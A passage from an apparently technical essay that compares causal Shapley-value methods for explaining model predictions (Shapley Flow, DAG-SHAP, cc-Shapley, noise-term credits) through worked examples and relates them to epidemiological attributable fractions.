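Noise terms usually can't be observed or changed, so Janzing and colleagues describe the calculation as a structure-preserving intervention on the variable itself. Someone looks at A's delay, draws a new value n′ from the distribution of N_B, and sets B's delay to A + n′. B still depends on A as before, and the joint distribution of the three delays stays the same. Since n′ is random, any relation between n′ and C's delay must be an effect of B. In contrast, do(B = b) would remove B's dependence on A.

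The contributions of all noise terms, including the target's own, add up to the target's variance across the population rather than the total shift for one case. Each noise term belongs to one variable, so it is easy to assign its credit to that variable. But the result depends on which variables the analyst includes. Leaving out train A makes N_A part of B's noise and raises B's contribution from 4 to 13. Janzing and colleagues consider this unavoidable, just as someone who doesn't know who wrote the first section of a document may credit the author who passed it on.

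The credits also depend on equations that the data and the graph do not determine. Let X and N be independent fair coins. If Y = X XOR N, X contributes half a bit of entropy to Y. If Y = N, X contributes nothing, although X and Y have the same joint distribution in both models. Janzing and colleagues defend this difference with the example of encryption, where a text contributes to its encrypted version even if nobody without the key can detect a relation between them.

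### Equal causes with unequal noise

Jung and colleagues show that intrinsic contributions violate causal symmetry, their axiom of equal credit for equal effects. Their counterexample is the chain V1 → V2 → Y with

V1 = U1, V2 = V1 OR U2, Y = V2 XOR U_Y

U1 and U2 are fair coins, and U_Y is 1 with probability 0.2. Setting V1 to 1 also makes V2 equal to 1, so setting either variable to 1 raises the probability of Y = 1 from 0.65 to 0.8. V1 and V2 therefore each have a do-Shapley value of 0.075.

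Now take a case with U1 = 1 and U2 = 0, and let v(T) be the expected value of Y given the noise terms in T. Learning U1 = 1 raises this value to 0.8. Learning U2 = 0 lowers it to 0.5, because V2 then has one way fewer to become 1. Learning both gives 0.8. The credits are

credit of V1 = 1/2 × (0.8 − 0.65) + 1/2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.225

credit of V2 = 1/2 × (0.5 − 0.65) + 1/2 × (0.8 − 0.8) = −0.075

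Jung and colleagues print V2's credit as +0.075, but it must be −0.075 for the credits to add up to the total of 0.15. The noise probabilities they list also do not produce their results, so the figures above use the ones that do, but symmetry fails either way.

Symmetry fails only between the features. The symmetry axiom doesn't require the two noise terms to receive equal credit, because one raises the expected value and the other lowers it. The credits among noise terms are ordinary Shapley values of a value function, so they satisfy all four axioms.

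### No credit for a blood test

In an anti-causal task, the target does not depend on any feature's noise. In the yes-or-no blood test, diabetes is determined before the reading exists, so its own noise accounts for all of its variance, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the breakfast and the reading both get zero credit. The credits add up correctly, but a doctor learns as little from them as from the do-Shapley values.

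Replacing the target with the best model's output does not help much. The output has a variance of 0.08, of which diabetes gets 0.06, the breakfast 0.02 and the reading nothing. Of the three, only the reading gives the model information about diabetes, but all of its variation comes from the other two. In the original example, where the reading has a random error, it would get credit only for that error.

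### Credit for arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, make the arrows of the causal graph the players, including the arrows into the model's output. They compare the case at hand with a background case and divide the difference between the two outputs. Each arrow acts as a channel that passes a variable's new value to one of its effects:

1. All variables start at their background values.
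2. A variable without causes switches to its new value and sends it along one of its arrows. The receiving variable updates and sends its own new value along one arrow, and so on until the change reaches the output.
3. Every arrow on this path gets credit for the change in the output.
4. The procedure goes back to the last variable with an unused arrow and continues from there. The final credits are averages over all orders in which the variables can use their arrows.

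For example, let X2 = 2X1, X3 = 3X1 and Y = 5X1 + X2 + X3, and let X1 change from 0 to 1. Y rises by 10, of which 5 comes directly from X1, 2 through X2 and 3 through X3. The arrows X1 → X2 and X2 → Y each get a credit of 2, because the same 2 units pass through both.

The credit entering an intermediate variable equals the credit leaving it, so the sum is the same across every cut, meaning any set of arrows that separates the starting variables from the output. The arrows leaving X1 carry 10 in total, as do the arrows entering Y. But adding up each feature's outgoing arrows, as Wang and colleagues suggest, gives 10 to X1, 2 to X2 and 3 to X3, which sums to 15. In a chain of four exact copies, each feature gets the whole total, so the sum is four times too large.

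A user can restore the sum by choosing one cut. Cutting at the arrows into Y gives credits of 5, 2 and 3, which are the marginal Shapley values and leave out X1's indirect effects. Cutting at the arrows out of X1 gives X1 all 10, as a cause-first order does. Keeping the credits on all the arrows avoids this choice but makes the chart more complicated.

Shapley Flow's axioms are efficiency, linearity, zero credit for arrows that never matter, and boundary consistency, which requires an arrow's credit to be the same whichever cut the user looks at. Wang and colleagues prove that only their method satisfies all four. The permitted orders take the place of a symmetry axiom, and symmetry can fail between arrows into the same output. Suppose a sensor sends its signal directly to input X3 of an alarm, and through a relay to inputs X1 and X2. The alarm goes off only if all three inputs receive the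 signal. The relay sends the signal to X1 and X2 consecutively, so X3 comes last half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The last input to receive the signal sets off the alarm, so the arrows from X1, X2 and X3 get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although the alarm depends on all three inputs in the same way.

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) reaches similar credits from the top down with recursive Shapley values. The method first divides the total among the variables without causes. It then divides each variable's amount among its outgoing arrows, based on how much the variable would have received if some of these arrows had not passed on the change. The amount that reaches the next variable is divided in the same way. Here too, the credits add up to the total for the starting variables and for the flow below them, but not for all features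 together.

Both methods can handle interactions that simpler measures miss. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) gives an example where X2 = X1 and Y = X1 × X2, so changing X1 from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1. Changing only the direct route has no effect because X2 is still 0, and changing only the route through X2 has no effect because the direct input is still 0. The standard direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero. Averaging over the two orders in which the routes can be changed gives each route 1/2.

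Wang and colleagues also applied their method to a model that predicts survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people. For one person, conditional Shapley values gave age a credit of −0.26, as if it protected against death, while marginal and asymmetric values gave it 0.10 and 0.16. The person's magnesium level suggested a higher age than the true one, so learning the true age lowered the predicted risk. The experiment used a deliberately simplified causal graph, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't establish the true effect of age.

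### Fixing one message at a time

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, which also gives credit to arrows but makes the credits of all features add up. An edge intervention fixes the value that one variable passes to one of its effects, without changing what it passes to the others. The value of a set of arrows is the model's expected output after fixing all of them. DAG-SHAP averages over every ordering in which the arrows into a variable come before the arrows out of it. A feature's credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows.

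One of the paper's examples shows how this works. X1 and N2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, X2 = X1 × N2, and the model returns X1 × X2. In the case at hand, both features are 1. The average output is 1/6, which leaves 5/6 to divide. In each of the three permitted orderings, the expected output goes from 1/6 to 1/4, then to 1/2 and finally to 1:

| Order in which someone fixes the arrows | Credit of X1 | Credit of X2 |
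|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → output, X2 → output | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → output, X1 → output | 7/12 | 1/4 |
| X1 → output, X1 → X2, X2 → output | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Sun and colleagues get 2/3 and 1/3 because they start from X1 = 0 in this example, although they define the method to start from the average output.

The credits for all arrows add up to the total change because the successive changes in every ordering do. The credits also add up when grouped by feature, since each arrow starts at exactly one feature. Symmetry between arrows fails, as it does for asymmetric Shapley values. When the programmed dose X1 acts only through the delivered dose X2, fixing X1 → X2 alone has the same effect as fixing X2 → output alone. But X1 → X2 must come first in the ordering, so it gets all the credit.

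Sun and colleagues want a method to have four properties:

- Causality: a feature's credit depends on how the output changes under appropriate interventions, not on observed correlations.
- Efficiency: the credits of all features add up to the output minus the baseline.
- Externality: a feature's credit takes account of contexts that include all its descendants, so that it can gain from cooperating with them.
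- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence, without what it owes to other features.

The paper proves that DAG-SHAP has all four properties, but its claim that no other method does is based on a table of eight methods, not a uniqueness theorem. If the three orderings above are given weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 instead of equal ones, the credits change to 11/24 and 3/8, but the paper's arguments for the four properties still apply.

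Making the noise terms the players also appears to satisfy the four properties, if one applies it to a single case as Jung and colleagues did. Noise terms are independent, so learning one is equivalent to setting it, and each can enter after the noise of its variable's descendants. This gives yet another division, as the last row shows. The table adds the paper's other example, in which X2 = X1 + N2, the output is the larger of the two features, and the case is X1 = 1, X2 = 2:

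| Method | Larger value: X1 | Larger value: X2 | Product: X1 | Product: X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, cause first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| DAG-SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Noise terms as players | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Sun and colleagues exclude the intrinsic contribution method because it measures uncertainty across a population and requires the structural equations, whereas DAG-SHAP needs only the graph and the feature distributions. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't make DAG-SHAP unique. They also say that Shapley Flow ignores what intermediate features add of their own, but Wang and colleagues attached a separate noise term to each variable to capture this. The last row of the table shows the credit on the arrows that leave these noise terms.

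The main experiment uses four features. X1 and X2 are uniform between 0 and 10, X3 and X4 each equal X1 + X2 plus their own noise from the same range, and the target is X1X3 + X2X4. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on these data and compared each method's credits with a benchmark:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 |
| Marginal Shapley | 19.80 |
| Conditional Shapley | 31.02 |
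| Causal Shapley | 58.75 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 78.92 |

The benchmark splits X1 and X2 into one copy per outgoing arrow, computes cause-first credits for the copies and adds up those credits. This is practically the same calculation as DAG-SHAP, so DAG-SHAP's small error is unsurprising. The experiment shows that the sampling works and that the other methods compute different quantities, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is correct. The comparison also leaves out Shapley Flow and the recursive method.

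The yes-or-no blood test shows a possible drawback of splitting a feature's influence. For the patient with a high reading and no large breakfast, a cause-first order gave the breakfast zero and the reading the whole shift of 0.8. DAG-SHAP also allows an ordering in which the reading reaches the model before the breakfast does, so the breakfast gets credit again. The amount depends on the model's output for a large breakfast with a low reading, a combination that never occurs. If that output is 1/5, the arrow from breakfast to reading gets −2/15 and the arrow from breakfast to model gets 4/15. Adding them gives the breakfast 2/15 and hides their opposite signs. The reading gets 2/3.

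## Is the unequal treatment a fault or a requirement?

Martin and Haufe call the unequal treatment of the scored feature and its context "vital" for two reasons. If the method intervened on the scored feature as well as the context, symptoms and test results would get no credit, because changing them does not change the disease. If it observed the context instead of intervening on it, a suppressor would get credit merely for removing noise from another feature. Both reasons are sound for a single contribution, but they don't prove that a method has to give up efficiency or symmetry.

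### What the argument establishes

The point about the scored feature applies to any method that scores the target itself. In a purely anti-causal task, E[Y | do(S)] equals E[Y] for every set S, so credits computed only from these terms are all zero. *Causal SHAP* (2025) has a similar problem. It multiplies each feature's Shapley weights by |W_j| / Σ|W_i|, where W_j is the total causal effect of feature j on the target, and then normalises the credits to sum to the prediction. In the blood test, neither the breakfast nor the reading affects diabetes, so this factor is 0/0 for both.

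*Causal SHAP* also claims to keep properties that imply all four Shapley axioms. That can't be true for a given value function, because by Shapley's theorem only the Shapley value satisfies all four, and the paper uses a different rule. Symmetry fails because two features that add the same amount to every context get different credit if their causal effects differ.

The point about the context assumes that a method scores every feature in every context. Cause-first asymmetric values don't. They give the breakfast a score of zero and still add up to the total shift.

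One can even remove the breakfast's credit and keep all four axioms. Let U be the set of features without an open path to the target, and let

v(S) = E[Y | U, S]

so that every context already includes U. The features in U carry no information about the target, even jointly, so v(empty set) is still E[Y]. They add nothing to any context and get zero, and the Shapley values of v sum to the total shift. In the yes-or-no blood test, U contains only the breakfast. A high reading gets the whole shift, which is 4/5 without a large breakfast and 0 with one. A hidden common cause of breakfast and reading would not change this.

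This construction fails for suppressors that are themselves informative. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, body mass index (BMI) raises both the risk of diabetes and the blood measurements, so it has an open path to the target and is not in U. A high BMI then gets the same misleading negative credit as with observational Shapley values. A cause-first order handles this case because BMI enters first and gets its one-feature score, which is also its cc-Shapley value.

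Suppressors can't be the whole reason why cc-Shapley credits fail to add up. Neither the two independent tests nor the laboratory result and its exact copy include a suppressor, yet in both examples the credits add up to too much. This happens because cc-Shapley gives a feature credit for evidence that another feature also provides. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the credits are meant to be shares of a whole.

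### Reasons to want a fixed sum

Jung and colleagues call it a "natural requirement" that the credits add up, since the aim is to attribute an effect to the features. Heskes and colleagues call efficiency a sensible property for any attribution method and start from it. Neither group argues the point much further, but a fixed sum has some practical advantages.

Efficiency lets a reader check the arithmetic. If the credits and the average prediction don't add up to the prediction, the calculation is wrong. This check is weak because it can't detect credit that went to the wrong feature. For example, the observational credits of 1/3 for skipping a large breakfast and 7/15 for a high reading still add up to the right total.

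A fixed sum also makes comparisons easier. Frye and colleagues found it helpful that the ordinary and asymmetric values for their income model had the same sum, so any increase in the value for sex under the asymmetric method lowered the other features' total by the same amount. Two charts of cc-Shapley values have no common total, so a feature can have a longer bar in one chart without mattering more relative to the other features.

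Finally, people like to add up the credits for a group of features, such as all those from one laboratory. If the credits are efficient, the group sums also add up to the total. But a group's sum usually differs from what the group would contribute by itself. If a dataset contains ten identical columns, observational Shapley values give nine of them together 90 per cent of the credit, although any one column contains all the information.

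### Causes that add up to more than 100 per cent

Epidemiologists have long dealt with causes whose contributions overlap. Their usual measure is the attributable fraction, the share of disease that would disappear without a given exposure. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines it with the do-operator as

[P(disease) − P(disease | do(X = x0))] / P(disease)

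where x0 is a baseline such as never having smoked.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. If all these differences are causal, 9 of every 12 cases among people who do both would not have occurred without smoking, and 8 of every 12 without alcohol. The attributable fractions are 75 and 67 per cent.

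They add up to 142 per cent because some cases needed both causes and count twice. Of the 11 cases above the background rate, smoking alone accounts for 3, alcohol alone for 2 and the combination for 6. There are several ways to get a sum of 11:

| Method of counting | Smoking | Alcohol | Combination | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases prevented by removing only that cause | 9 | 8 | – | 17 |
| Remove smoking first, then alcohol | 9 | 2 | – | 11 |
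| Remove alcohol first, then smoking | 3 | 8 | – | 11 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley value) | 6 | 5 | – | 11 |
| Separate share for the combination | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

Epidemiologists have developed versions of all these approaches. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* defines a sequential fraction as the joint fraction for S and j minus the joint fraction for S. This is a marginal contribution, and averaging it over all orders gives a Shapley value. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) gives such fractions a causal definition that includes the indirect effects of removing one risk factor on others. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) divides the total in a chosen order, much as asymmetric Shapley values do. *Disease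 Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) makes the shares sum to 100 per cent by including shares for interactions and for all remaining factors.

Rothman and Greenland argue that attributable fractions need not add up to 100 per cent, because their sum "has no upper limit". In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left much less than 40 per cent for work to explain. This reply is fallacious, because the same case of cancer can have both smoking and asbestos among its causes.

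The mistake has been hard to eradicate. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, describes Richard Doll and Richard Peto's well-known 1981 table of the causes of cancer deaths. Their best estimates added up to 97 per cent, and many readers took them as shares of a whole. In a 1985 version, the total was given as "200 or more", with an explanation that the earlier sum was a coincidence. Krieger also cites phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that is both 100 per cent genetic and 100 per cent environmental, because it leads to intellectual disability only if the diet contains phenylalanine.

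The contributions of several causes can add up to less than 100 per cent, although Krieger says they must exceed it. If either of two exposures could have caused every case on its own, removing just one prevents no cases, so both attributable fractions are zero.

Requiring attributions to add up to a total can also hide what an intervention would achieve. The Global Burden of Disease study assigns each loss of health to a single cause, so the assigned losses add up to the total. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* points out that removing a cause would reduce the loss by exactly the assigned amount only if the causes were independent, which they rarely are.

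### When a whole has real parts

Some effects can be divided among their causes. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can answer this because it has a separate law for each force, neither force depends on whether the other is present, and the two add up. Similarly, a feature in an additive model with independent inputs contributes the same amount in every context, so there is only one sensible way to divide the prediction.

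Rothman and Greenland's example of yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl, is different. A bird develops it only if it has the right genes and eats yellow corn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that efficiency and symmetry force equal shares whenever an outcome requires every member of a group, so the genes and the corn would each get half the credit. This equal split follows from the axioms, and no fact about the bird supports it.

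Some philosophers criticise the similar idea that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of moral responsibility. Suppose a factory releases enough poison to kill all the fish in a lake. Its owner seems no less responsible if a second factory released just as much on the same day. It is more plausible that each owner is only partly responsible if both doses were needed to kill the fish, though philosophers disagree about this too. However, the people who fish in the lake lost a definite amount of money, so it makes sense for the compensation payments to add up to that amount.

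Everyday judgments of responsibility may not add up to a fixed total either. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* begins with a council election in Kentucky in which two candidates tied at 669 votes. Efficiency and symmetry would give each of one candidate's 669 supporters 1/669 of the credit for avoiding defeat, but the candidate would have lost if any one of them had not voted.

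### Outcomes and predictions

The objection about interactions also applies to predictions. If a model predicts yellow shanks only for birds with both the gene and the corn, the prediction has no separate parts either. The total shift in the prediction is a definite number, as is the total of 11 extra cancer cases, but neither total determines how it should be divided.

Another of Rothman and Greenland's objections applies mainly to outcomes. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains of fowl and concludes that yellow shanks are genetic. Another owns only the susceptible strain, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to the rest, and concludes that yellow shanks depend on diet. Suppose a quarter of each flock has yellow shanks. For an affected bird, the total shift is 3/4 in both flocks, but observational Shapley values and cc-Shapley values attribute all of it to the gene in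 the first flock and all of it to the corn in the second. In a third flock, where half the birds have the gene and half of each group eat yellow corn, each cause gets 3/8.

These credits all make sense as explanations of why the prediction for this bird is above the flock's average, because corn that every bird eats cannot explain a difference between birds. They contradict each other as statements about what causes yellow shanks, so they are better read as comparisons with a particular population.

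The analogy with epidemiology also gives cc-Shapley only limited support. Both methods give up the requirement that the credits add up to the total, but each attributable fraction still has a definite meaning. A fraction of 75 per cent, for example, describes what would happen if smokers who drink had never smoked. The reading's cc-Shapley value of 7/15 has no such direct meaning, because it averages two contributions, 2/15 and 4/5, that measure different things. This is a reason to report the separate contributions alongside the credits, as Martin and Haufe do for some features in their diabetes example.

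### Equal information or causal position

The basic case for symmetry is that a method should treat features alike unless there is a reason to favour one. Martin and Haufe themselves use this reasoning to choose Shapley's weights, since a random order requires no further assumptions about which context to use. Frye and colleagues consider symmetry a reasonable initial expectation, but argue that causal knowledge can provide a reason to depart from it. Companeetz and colleagues blame the axiom when Shapley values fail to distinguish heavily correlated features. The subtitle of *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* describes the asymmetric Shapley value as "an honest importance metric".

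When a cause and its effect carry the same information, an honest explanation could favour either one. One person may want to know where the information came from, and another may want to know what acted on the outcome directly. Jung and colleagues' causal symmetry axiom gives features equal credit when they have equal effects on the outcome, so even a method designed around causes can keep a form of symmetry. People disagree mostly about what should make two features count as equal.

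The unequal cc-Shapley credits of a laboratory result and its copy reflect a difference in robustness. Tampering with the copy leaves the original intact, while tampering with the original also changes the copy. An equal split would hide this difference. But for a doctor who has no reason to suspect tampering, the two entries are interchangeable, so giving one twice the credit is misleading.

Psychological research doesn't settle whether the unequal treatment is a fault. Heskes and colleagues cite two theories, one that favours averaging over orderings and one that favours root causes, but both concern how people explain events by their causes. A doctor who reads a test result is judging evidence, so it isn't clear that either theory applies to a symptom or its copy. The user studies they call for would have to give participants a specific task, because the same explanation could help with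 one task and mislead in another.

### Matching the method to the question

Someone auditing a model wants to know which inputs change its output, so the most important requirement is that an input the model ignores gets zero credit. Marginal Shapley values of the output meet this requirement. Efficiency is also useful, because the auditor wants to account for the whole output. The cc-Shapley values for the target give the breakfast zero credit, which could mislead the auditor into thinking that the model ignores it. If the auditor then deleted the breakfast field, a retrained model would return 1/3 for every high reading, instead of 1/5 or 1 depending on the breakfast.

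A researcher looking for features associated with an outcome, such as possible markers of a disease, needs a method that gives no credit to unrelated features, but has little need for credits that add up to a fixed total. One-feature scores are enough if interactions don't matter, and cc-Shapley values can include interactions if the causal graph is known. The likely mistake is to read the length of a cc-Shapley bar as the strength of an association. For example, the laboratory result gets about twice the credit of its slightly imperfect copy, although the two are almost equally informative on their own. If equal information should get equal credit, one-feature scores are the better guide.

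When planning an intervention, a feature that has no effect on the outcome should get zero credit, which is the causal irrelevance axiom of the do-Shapley values. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, high BMI and high glucose both get positive cc-Shapley credit. Lowering BMI would reduce the risk of diabetes, but lowering glucose would not. A cc-Shapley chart doesn't show this difference, so it could easily mislead a planner.

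Efficiency can also mislead a planner. In the cancer example, with people who neither smoke nor drink as the baseline, smoking has a do-Shapley value of 6 cases. But if the people who do both gave up only smoking, and their rate fell to that of people who only drink, 9 cases would be prevented. The credits of Jung and colleagues approximate the effects of many possible interventions, which is useful for a first comparison. Someone with a particular plan should estimate its effect directly.

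An investigator tracing a root cause has to treat the source of a problem differently from something that merely passed it on. Symmetry between equally informative features is then undesirable, but efficiency is helpful because it shows whether the explanation covers the whole problem. Cause-first asymmetric values suit this purpose if interactions are weak. If the structural equations are known, the noise terms can show what each variable added of its own. Cc-Shapley values can mislead the investigator. In the pump example, they give the programmed and delivered doses equal credit, so an investigator could conclude that the nurse and the pump were equally at fault, although the pump correctly delivered the dose the nurse had programmed.
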